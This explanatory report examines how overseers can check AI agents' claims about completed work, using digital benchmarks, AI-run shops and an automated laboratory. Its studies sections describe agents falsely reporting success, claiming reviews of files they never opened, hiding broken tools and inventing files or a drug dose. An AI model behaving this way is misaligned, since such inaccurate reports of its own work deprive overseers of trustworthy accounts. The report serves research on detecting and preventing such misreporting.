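# Verifying AI agents' claims about work in the physical world

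## What makes a claim about physical work hard to check

AI agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, databases and payment accounts. Most of their work stays inside computers, but an agent with a budget can also hire people. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna, an agent that runs a San Francisco shop for the company Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers for the store. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a marketplace where an agent searches people's profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once the work is done. One task was to find a tree that looked thirsty and water it. RentAHuman, a site of this kind, had more than 11,000 job ads in February 2026, according to Semafor. The agent that ordered the work usually also tells its employer that the work is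 finished, and the employer often cannot go and look.

Suppose a city asks an agent to replace 400 air filters in the ventilation units of its public buildings. The agent orders the filters, books contractors and pays their invoices. A month later it reports that all 400 units have new filters, but nobody from the city has opened a unit.

The agent's statement is an *outcome claim*, a claim that something is now true of the world. By contrast, "I sent work orders to six contractors" describes steps taken, which a clerk can check from a desk. The agent is the *reporter*, the party that makes the outcome claim, and here it also directed the work. The city is the *overseer*, the party that relies on the claim and can act on it, for instance by refusing to pay or by sending a contractor back. The *verifier* checks the claim for the overseer and may be an auditor, a regulator, a researcher or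 another AI model.

### The report, the record and the world

A verifier could look at the agent's report to the city, the record of its actions (its log of orders, messages, photos and payments), or the state of the world, which here means the filters in the 400 units. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinctions for software. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A program can look up a reservation in a fraction of a second, while checking a filter takes a person with a ladder and a key.

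Comparing the report with the record easily catches one kind of falsehood. If the log contains orders for only 380 filters, the claim of 400 is an *overclaim*, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) overclaimed in this way when they reported that they had fully reviewed files they had never opened.

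Now suppose the log is complete. For unit 212, the agent placed an order, a contractor accepted it, the contractor uploaded a photo of a clean filter and sent an invoice, and the agent paid. But the contractor had photographed the new filter in its box and left the old one in the unit. The agent's report is a *false success*, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system or the world shows that it is not. Checking the report against the whole log would reveal no error, because the agent took every step it reported.

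The same thing happens in software, where checking is far easier. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent did make the edit, but the page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default didn't change what the user saw.

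Maintenance records can list work as complete when it has not been done, as audits of US federal buildings have found in cases that involved no AI. For *COVID-19* (2022), the Office of Inspector General of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's landlord, inspected air filters in buildings that GSA owns or leases. According to the maintenance records for the Switzer Building in Washington, the contractor discarded all filters on March 31, 2021, but auditors who opened the units that September found dirty filters dated July and September 2019. For *Building Maintenance Contractors Are Not Complying with Their GSA Contracts* (2024), the same office followed up 49 maintenance orders at six buildings. Contractors had not completed 34 of them, and had marked some of those as complete. In New York, a contractor closed an order for a valve that was leaking over an electrical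 control panel, and two months later the auditors found a recycling bin under the valve, catching the water. The auditors chose the buildings and orders by judgement, including two buildings because of complaints, so 34 in 49 is not an estimate of the rate across federal buildings.

It is harder to tell how often AI agents misreport the state of the world than how often they misreport their own actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, counted 679 accounts of agents misreporting their actions and 213 of agents misreporting the state of their environment. These counts include only failures that users noticed. A missing filter on a library's roof is likely to escape notice for longer than a missing edit in a file the user has open, so the ratio of 213 to 679 probably understates the problem for physical work.

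A claim about physical work is harder to check when it passes through several agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an agent A that delegates to B, which delegates to C. A must check B's own work and use an attestation signed by C to check that B verified C's work. The signature establishes who made the claim and who is accountable for it, but not whether C did the work, such as changing a filter. The same paper limits direct checking of outcomes to cases where the delegator has the capability, tools and authority to do it. Even a delegator with the authority to inspect may be refused access. At an office complex in Atlanta, the landlord's property manager at first refused to let federal auditors into the mechanical rooms, although the lease gave the government a right of entry.

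Evidence of physical work also decays. In Lubbock, Texas, a contractor marked the coils of an air handler as cleaned on April 14, 2022, and a government representative found them dirty on June 23. To decide whether the contractor had cleaned them, the representative had to judge whether clean coils could get that dirty in ten weeks, and thought they could not. A filter with a date printed on its frame is easier to judge than a coil, and a swept floor is harder to judge than either.

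Instruments do not remove the difficulty. Ventilation units often carry a gauge that measures how strongly the filter resists the air, so that staff know when to change the filter. At the Forrestal Building in Washington, the manager told the auditors that most of these gauges did not work. A dead gauge is at least visibly broken, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points to a worse case, in which a sensor still gives a plausible number after a calibration fault.

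### Four ways the claim can be false

The simplest false claim is an invented one. For example, thirty contractors never reply, and the agent fills in their rows anyway so that its table totals 400. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents did something similar with expense bills. When they couldn't read the images, they made up entries to move the task forward. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes an exchange in which Luna, the shop agent, talked to NBC News about tea that the shop does not sell. Luna later wrote, "I don't know why I said that." Invention is comparatively easy to catch because an invented filter has no order or invoice.

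A claim can also rest on selected or altered readings. Suppose the contractors measure the airflow at all 400 units after the work. The agent could report the 60 best results accurately but mislead by presenting them as typical. Records can also be altered. At an office building in Rockville, Maryland, the federal auditors found a filter clogged with dust whose date someone appeared to have changed from January 4 to September 7, 2021, the day before the inspection. At National Square in Washington, paper logs on the units showed no filter change for more than a year, though the landlord's chief engineer had described quarterly changes. When the auditors returned six days later, they found new filters and no logs. The managers said they had destroyed the logs.

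Other claims are true only under the conditions of the test. If the city announces that it will inspect 40 units on Monday, the contractors can fit good filters in those 40 over the weekend. The inspector's findings will then be accurate for those units but misleading about the other 360. The federal auditors found that new filters went in after notice of the inspection or just before it at three government-owned buildings and six leased spaces. For the owned buildings, they wrote that they could no longer assess what had been there before. Machines can also be designed to perform better during a test. In vehicle regulation, a *defeat device* is a part or program that makes emission controls work less well outside the official test, though courts disagree on the exact scope of the term.

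The last way is the hardest to see by inspecting an equipment room, because every filter is there. The agent reports that its programme gave 400 units clean filters that they would otherwise have lacked. But an existing maintenance contract covered 250 of those units, and its crews would have changed the filters the same month, so the programme's real contribution is 150. The agent used a wrong *baseline*, the estimate of what would have happened without the work, from which the benefit is calculated. Measuring the 400 units cannot expose the error, because the baseline describes events that did not happen. The verifier has to find a fair comparison, such as similar buildings outside the programme.

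Comparisons over time can also mislead when the method of counting changes. New York City's housing authority had reported large falls in the number of open repair orders and in the time repairs took. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Housing Authority’s Maintenance and Repair* found that at least part of the improvement came from changes in how the authority categorised and closed orders, rather than from faster repairs.

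### Independence is several questions

An *independent measurement*, in the strict sense, is one that the reporter does not take, pay for or choose, and cannot alter. A check can meet some of these conditions and fail others, although people often treat independence as a single property that a check has or lacks.

A claim is harder to check when whoever did the work also supplies or judges the evidence. In the filter example, the contractor photographs its own work and the agent judges the photo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that using the acting model as the only judge creates correlated error, meaning whatever misled the model during the work may mislead it again during the check. People who check their own work have the same problem. The federal maintenance contracts required each contractor to inspect a sample of its own completed orders. At a site in Suitland,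 Maryland, the contractor reviewed 35 orders and passed them all, but auditors found that six had been late. The employee who did the reviews said they had not known the deadlines. At four of the six buildings, the government representative who was supposed to review these self-inspections had never done so.

An AI agent might pay an outside firm from the project's budget to inspect the work. The firm would have done none of the work itself, but its next contract would depend on the agent whose claim it is checking.

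An inspector paid by the city is still of limited use if the agent chooses the time and place of the inspection. At the nine sites with freshly changed filters, the auditors worked for the government, but giving notice of their visit was enough to spoil the evidence.

A claim is harder to check when the agent making it also controls the raw data. If the inspector's readings go into a database that the agent maintains and summarises, the city sees only the summary. In Atlanta, the federal auditors asked for a building's maintenance records and received an email in which the property manager listed the dates of filter changes, with no logs to support them. The government's building manager also passed on the landlord's assurance that it used only MERV 13 filters, a high grade on a scale that rates how well filters capture particles, but the auditors had found MERV 8 filters running on the fourth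 floor.

A *back-check* does well on all four questions. It tests a report by measuring a sample of the reported cases a second time. After the agent has reported, the city would pick some of the 400 units at random, send its own inspector to them without notice, and keep the readings. The number of units to check depends on how common false claims are and on what happens when the city catches one.

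### Error and intent

When the filter in unit 212 turns out to be old, often nobody can tell whether the agent lied. The photo may have misled it, or it may have skipped the photo and reported completion because reports usually end that way. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, found agents reporting success after making no progress. It offers two possible explanations, that the model misjudged the situation or that it used the report as a default way to exit, but could not tell from the agents' behaviour alone which was correct. *MCAIR* (2026), which tries to detect false completion reports, defines them as a mismatch between the report and the observed course of the work, and expressly does not treat them as evidence of intentional deception.

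A check can be useful without establishing whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake. At National Square, the chief engineer explained the low-grade filters by saying that an employee had marked them MERV 8 by mistake. The manufacturer told the auditors that it marks the rating before shipping. Whether the engineer was lying or confused, the lease required a better filter. The city likewise needs to replace the unit's filter in either case, and it can use the share of false claims to judge how far to rely on the next report. Intent matters more for what happens afterwards, such as a penalty or a change of contractor. It also affects whether the check will keep working, because a party that means to mislead will adapt to it, while one that makes honest mistakes mostly won't. Since the city cannot tell in advance which kind of party it is dealing with, it is safer to design a check that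 would still work against deliberate deception.

### Why older fields are a useful comparison

Claims about vehicle and factory emissions, carbon credits and companies' sustainability have the same structure as the filter example. (A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, kept out of the air or removed from it.) The party that does the work reports the result, money or permission depends on the report, and the overseer cannot see gas that was never emitted. These fields have also existed long enough to have cases where someone later measured the result, so the claim and the check can be compared with the truth. There are few such cases for AI agents so far.

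Firms and AI agents differ mainly in why they report as they do. A firm weighs the gain from a false report against the chance and size of a fine. An agent's conduct comes from its training and instructions, and small changes in its situation can change that conduct a lot. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, gave nine models unfinished tasks and asked for their status. The models falsely reported completion 6.2% of the time. When the researchers withdrew a tool that the task needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%, though the task was just as unfinished and no fine or payment had changed. The experiment made both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

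Lessons about penalties therefore apply more readily to the company that builds or deploys an agent than to the agent itself, while lessons about measurement need less adjustment. Training adds another risk, because an agent rewarded whenever its filter photos pass inspection may learn to produce photos that pass, whether or not the work was done. One protection is a *held-out check*, whose results are never used to train or reward the agent, so that the agent does not learn to satisfy it. The city could do this by keeping the results of its unannounced visits from whoever trains the agent.

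## AI agents' reports compared with what they had done

Researchers have measured misreporting mostly in digital work, where a program can compare thousands of reports with the results.

### Customer service runs checked against a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In the larger one, tau2-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, a retailer or a phone company, and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent can use tools to read and change the company's records. After the conversation, a program compares the records with what the task required. If the customer was due a refund and the records don't show one, the run has failed, whatever the agent told the customer.

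Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that claimed success or admitted failure. "All set" or "successfully" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. The search found 616 false successes, or 36% of the failures, and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A hand check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

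The 36% is a share of failed runs, and false reports of success made up only 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one such claim in fourteen was false. Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, although Qwen's developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. In these runs, the Qwen model tended to reason about why the action should have worked without checking the records to see whether it had.

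In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field, so Advani did not need to search for phrases. A run is a false success if the field contains "success" but the benchmark's tests of the app data fail. Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, along with runs that stopped without writing anything. In 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent had written "success". The agents used old models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the rate may be different for current agents.

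The rate also varied by app, from 65.2% for Amazon tasks to 94.5% for Spotify tasks. Advani attributes this to the concrete changes that Amazon tasks require, such as placing an order, where a failure is harder to hide. If that is right, physical work is closer to the Spotify tasks, because the agent gets no error message when an old filter is left in its frame, whereas a shopping site returns one when a purchase fails.

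### Does a second observer make agents more honest?

On tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the phone company's tasks. Only the agent can change anything in the airline and retail tasks. In the phone tasks, the customer also has access to the system and can check, for example, whether the connection works when the agent says it does.

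The contrast suggests that a second observer reduces false success. The agent might become more careful about what it claims, or the customer might reply that the phone still has no signal, so that the agent tries again or hands the case to a human instead of ending on a false claim. The customer's correction would help an overseer even if the agent became no more honest.

But the contrast does not show that the observer caused the difference. Only one of the three sets of tasks had an observing customer, and it produced just 15 false successes. It also differed from the others in subject and probably in difficulty, since agents failed 11% of the phone tasks and 22% of the rest. The labelling may also have contributed. One phrase that marked a false success was about refunds, which fits a retailer better than a phone with no signal. A transfer to a human marked an honest failure, and that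 is a natural way for an unsolved technical problem to end. Advani treats the effect of an observer as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by running the same phone tasks with a customer who can see the phone and with one who cannot.

### AI judges that read the transcript

An overseer with thousands of runs cannot read them all, and few physical tasks have a database to query. A common substitute is an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, with five different prompts, on 295 of the tau2-bench runs.

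The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge's answer becomes a score for how likely the run is to be a false success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not improve on that result.

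Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Whatever the outcome, three of the judges rated runs with words like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised the scores of four of the five judges by less than 0.08. A judge without the closing message still has to work out whether the agent changed the right booking correctly, which can be as hard as the original task.

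Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54. This result is weaker evidence against the judges, because the test set contained false successes and honest failures but no real successes. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges on tau2-bench. They learn from labelled examples which words and two-word phrases in a run are associated with false success, giving more weight to rare ones. On tasks absent from the training examples, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When Advani set one to flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

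A detector trained on the sequence of app calls scored 0.95 on AppWorld. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read data repeatedly without changing any, and the detector learned this pattern. But it was distinguishing false successes from failures that the agent had already admitted in its status field, so the score overstates how useful it would be to an overseer.

The detectors depend heavily on wording. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed roughly 20 to 25% of verdicts, for both detectors and judges. Training also requires labelled examples, so before a city could train a detector on reports about filters, someone would have to open several hundred units to find out which reports were false.

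A newer model did much better on a narrower task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, that splits a coding agent's report into separate claims and compares each with the log. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were correct. Given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. The overall score, macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93% for the detector and 80% for the one-sentence request.

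The poor results in Advani's test may partly reflect older judges, from 2024 and 2025, and prompts that asked for a single verdict on the whole run. Advani's answer key also came from the database, while the annotators of the coding reports worked from the same logs that the detector read. The coding evaluation left out claims that the logs could not settle. A perfect score on it would therefore not help with unit 212, where the log is complete and the old filter is still in place.

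### How often reports go wrong in ordinary coding

Of 435 annotated reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. The reports came from a random sample of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, so this rate reflects everyday work. However, the projects were public and their developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies could be different.

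*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, a far lower rate. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. A report with the wrong number of to-do items counts toward the 37%, while the severe cases include agents that falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. An overseer of physical work would need to decide which rate matters, since a miscounted box of filters may be harmless but a false claim that an inspector approved the work is not.

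### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, presents OverclaimBench, a set of tests in which the basic work is reading files that the agent can open. In the five scenarios, an agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a computer system, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. In every scenario, the files together fit within the amount of text that each model can take in at once.

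Twelve models each worked through every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded everything the agents' tools returned. They counted a file as "touched" if the agent, or a subagent working for it, received at least one line that appears in no other file, so one search result could be enough. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

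In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed in its report that the review was complete. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked how it scoped the review. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

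An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the sorting. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges because a program had already used the log to identify the files the agent had missed. The model received that list and only had to decide what the agent had claimed about those files in its report.

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a fault in the code. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. These figures pool all five scenarios, so part of the difference could arise because some scenarios had both more overclaiming and harder defects. In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew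 the review still had to be finished.

The researchers used large file collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% rate is therefore for long, tedious reviews and should not be applied to every task. However, replacing 400 filters is also long and tedious.

Delegation did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to use subagents or prohibited it. Agents required to delegate were more likely to touch every file, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that coordinates contractors similarly bases its final report on work that others did and described to it.

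### Broken tools and invented files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents would admit that they could not do the requested work. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was missing or broken, or the file was useless or did not exist. The idea of upward deception comes from research on organisations, where subordinates hide bad news from superiors. They count a report as upward deception if it gives a better impression of the work than the log does.

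| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the tools for reading the file | The agent answered without reporting that it could not open the file | 62.5% |
| Supplied a file without the necessary information | The agent answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| Made the file unreadable and put a similar one beside it | The agent used the similar file without saying so | 53.6% |
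| Requested a download but provided no download tool | The agent did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
| Requested a document that does not exist | The agent did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

When the requested document did not exist, some agents also wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the download, in 45% of runs on average. The researchers counted an agent as honest if its reply or the file contained any hint that the text was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but always labelled them, so its rate was zero. In one log, an agent looking for a drug's dose recorded that it had found none and then gave a specific dose.

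An invented file is more troublesome than an invented sentence because it can pass a simple check. A verifier who looks in the folder will find a document with the right name. To discover that it was invented, the verifier has to ask where it came from or compare it with the original source.

Guo and colleagues then told three of the models to avoid guessing and to report anything that went wrong. The rate of concealment fell from 64% to 25% for one model, 83% to 50% for another and 78% to 30% for the third. These are large improvements from a few lines of text, but the rates are still too high for an overseer to accept reports unchecked. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also helped. An agent that can reply only with A, B, C or D cannot report that a file would not open, and a maintenance form with only a date and a box for "complete" creates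 the same problem.

All 11 models came out in 2025 or earlier, but the problem has continued. The incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench came from much newer models with working tools.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs gives AI agents real businesses to run to study how they behave. In its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, the agent Luna makes the decisions and people do the physical work. According to Fortune, each of the company's businesses has a lead agent, with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Labs, rather than Luna, formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

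Luna made a false claim about the shop's lease as well as about the tea it described to NBC News. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which relays NBC's reporting, Luna claimed to have signed the lease, although the law required a human notary. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said that he and fellow co-founder Lukas Petersson had signed it.

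Both false claims could have been checked without visiting the shop. Luna's purchase orders would presumably have contained no tea, and a lease names the people who sign it. The claims came to light because a journalist was interviewing Luna and could check its answers with other people. A customer who asked about tea by phone might have made a wasted trip. PYMNTS notes that Luna used a faster, cheaper model for speech than for writing, and that the speech model was more prone to confusion, which may partly explain the errors.

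When a Sherwood News interviewer asked whether Luna was in effect the chief executive, Luna said it owned and operated the shop and handled hiring, purchasing and pricing. It is fair to say that Luna operated the shop if Andon Labs' account is accurate, but the claim of ownership is hard to reconcile with the fact that the founders signed the lease and their company employs the workers. The question may have encouraged Luna to overstate its role.

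A sceptical reader on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from those of humans. Andon Market replied in *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website. The post described dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and listed some recent ones, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Because this was another report rather than the logs, an outsider still could not tell how often a person at Andon Labs had stepped in.

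Even a written record helps only if someone consults it. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but had forgotten it, and had to be reminded to look it up.

A café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona in charge. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Mona runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. By the time of the article, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Claims about money are among the easier ones to check in such a business because banks and card companies keep their own records.

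*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

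These were bad decisions rather than false reports, since Mona really did order the eggs. They matter here because the baristas caught them. An auditor reading the log would have found a valid order, a delivery and a payment, and nothing about a missing stove. The baristas saw the problem because they were in the kitchen, and they could tell Mona directly, much like the tau2-bench customer with the phone. But this safeguard is fragile, because the baristas depend on the agent they are correcting for their shifts, and a worker who had skipped a cleaning job would have no reason to point it out.

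Several outlets have repeated the stories about Luna, but the repetition adds little evidence. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident database, classifies the shop's errors as harms that have already occurred. The entry draws on press articles, so writing it did not require anyone at the OECD to visit the shop, and its explanatory text is labelled as AI-generated.

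### Paying for a photograph

An agent that hires a stranger for an hour has no staff, such as baristas, to correct it. On the marketplace that JURIST described, an agent posts a task and pays once the work is done, so it needs evidence of completion. A photograph is the obvious choice because the worker already carries a camera and the agent can examine the image in seconds. But if the photograph also triggers the payment, the worker is in practice paid for the photograph rather than the work.

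If a worker is asked to water a dry tree and sends a photo of wet soil around a trunk, the photo is decent evidence that some tree had wet soil beneath it. It does not show that this was the right tree, that the tree needed water, or that the worker rather than the rain watered it. A location tag and a time stamp narrow the possibilities, but both come from the worker's phone, and the worker may be able to change them. Image generators have also made it easy to produce a convincing picture of a tree that never existed.

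A useful photograph of one of the city's filters would show the unit's number, the date and the new filter seated in its frame. But it would show only a single moment, so a contractor could produce 400 accurate photographs with one filter by fitting it, photographing it and moving it to the next unit. The photographs also wouldn't show problems such as air leaking around the edge of the frame.

Photographs verify some claims much better than others. A picture of a sign in a shop window, taken from the street with the neighbouring shops in view, shows the person who ordered the sign most of what they want to know. A photograph is less useful for checking that a bolt has been tightened, because a tight bolt looks much like a loose one. The value of a photograph depends on whether the result is visible and tied to a recognisable place, and on how much the worker would save by faking it.

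As in the filter example, the agent that ordered the work usually also judges the photograph. The studies of AI judges did not test photographs, so they give no error rate for judging them. But they show judges treating signs of completion as proof that the work was done, and a photograph sent to obtain payment is such a sign. An overseer who sees only the agent's verdict cannot tell if the agent has made this mistake.

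### What nobody has counted

The digital studies calculated their rates from totals of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, 774 incomplete file reviews and 435 coding reports. No comparable count exists for Luna or Mona. Nobody has published a month of Luna's claims about the shop with the results of checking all of them, or even a random sample. The known errors are those that a journalist or a barista noticed and thought worth retelling, and stories about unusual errors, such as the one about exploding eggs, spread further than stories about mundane ones. Many of the stories also come from Andon Labs, which runs the businesses.

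The true rate for physical work could be higher than the digital rates, because the agent gets less feedback from the world, or lower, because people on site correct it. The anecdotes are not enough to tell which. Claims by an automated materials laboratory can be examined more closely, because its operators published measurements that outside scientists could check.

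## An automated laboratory's claim to have made new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make inorganic powders such as metal oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Outside chemists concluded that none of them was new. In January 2026 the authors corrected the paper, reducing the count to 36 compounds out of 57 and removing "novel" from the title.

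The dispute is about whether the robots' products were the compounds the lab's software identified, and whether other chemists had made those compounds before. Nobody disputes that the robots mixed and heated the powders as the record shows.

### From a database to a powder

The team began with the Materials Project, a database of compounds whose properties researchers have calculated, including many that exist only as predictions. It looked for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue with about 200,000 entries on known crystals. Removing those that appeared in two other collections of published experiments left 432, and removing those likely to react with air left 146. From these the team chose targets whose ingredients it could easily get.

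A model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, by analogy with similar compounds, and another model proposed a temperature. Robotic arms weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes. Software then estimated what the product contained. If the target made up more than half of it, the lab moved on to other work. Otherwise a planning program used the result to propose another recipe, until the target appeared or the recipes ran out. The lab tried 355 recipes in all.

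Northwestern University's Helix (2026) describes the A-Lab as "human-free", but people loaded the ingredients, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults. They also analysed some X-ray measurements by hand when the software's analysis was poor.

### What an X-ray pattern shows

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. When X-rays hit it, the scattered waves reinforce one another at certain angles and cancel out at others. An instrument that sweeps through the angles records a row of peaks called the diffraction pattern. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where inside it. The pattern of a powder containing several compounds includes the peaks of each one, and these often overlap.

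Calculating the pattern of a known structure is straightforward, but working out the structure from a pattern is harder because different structures can give the same pattern. Chemists therefore guess which compounds a powder contains, calculate the pattern those compounds would give, and compare it with the measured one. In a method called Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit and the share of each compound until the two patterns match as closely as possible. A single number expresses the remaining mismatch.

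A small mismatch means that the guess is compatible with the measurement, but another guess might fit just as well. If the model misses a peak altogether, the whole structure can be wrong, yet the missed peak may add no more to the mismatch than slight errors in the shapes of the other peaks.

Ordered and disordered compounds are especially easy to confuse. Suppose tin and antimony can both occupy the same kind of position in a crystal. In an ordered compound, each metal has its own positions, like the black and white tiles of a chequerboard, while in a disordered one the two metals fill the positions at random. Ordering can add peaks or change their heights, but only to the extent that the two metals scatter X-rays differently. How strongly a metal scatters X-rays depends on how many electrons it has. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally,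 so ordering them has little effect on the peaks.

This caused trouble for the A-Lab because the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. Its calculations put a whole atom in every position, so they cannot represent a position that is half tin and half antimony. A compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can therefore appear in the Materials Project as an ordered structure with no match in the ICSD. The team's search for unreported compounds would then select it.

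### The judge inside the laboratory

The A-Lab's own software evaluated the lab's products. The software had a physical measurement to work from, unlike the AI judges that read customer-service transcripts, but the same team built it, chose the targets and reported the results.

For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements, plus the predicted pattern of the target. The network analysed each measurement 100 times, with a random half of certain connections switched off each time, and the most frequent answer became the result. All 100 answers came from the same trained network, so agreement among them would not reveal an error they shared.

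Another program then carried out the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues describe its training in the paper's supplement. They rewarded the program for reducing the mismatch and penalized it for crashing the fitting software or taking too many steps without progress. The reward did not depend on whether some other compound would have fitted better. They trained the program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two compounds. In the A-Lab, it had to handle targets of up to six elements, often mixed with by-products.

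A mistaken success also affected what the lab did next. Once the software reported enough of the target, the lab stopped working on it, so no later experiment could reveal the mistake. The software's readings also went into a database of reactions that the lab used to plan other recipes.

### What the outside chemists found

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted on X about problems with the work. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then contacted Palgrave and proposed a fuller analysis. The resulting paper was *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

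The critics worked from the plots in the A-Lab paper's supplement, not from the powders or the instrument's files. Their program for turning graphs back into numbers had trouble with the dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed each measured curve by adding the plotted mismatch to the plotted fit. They then tried fitting known compounds to these curves, using the same refinement software as the A-Lab. They acknowledged that the reconstructed data were worse than the originals and that others might improve on their fits.

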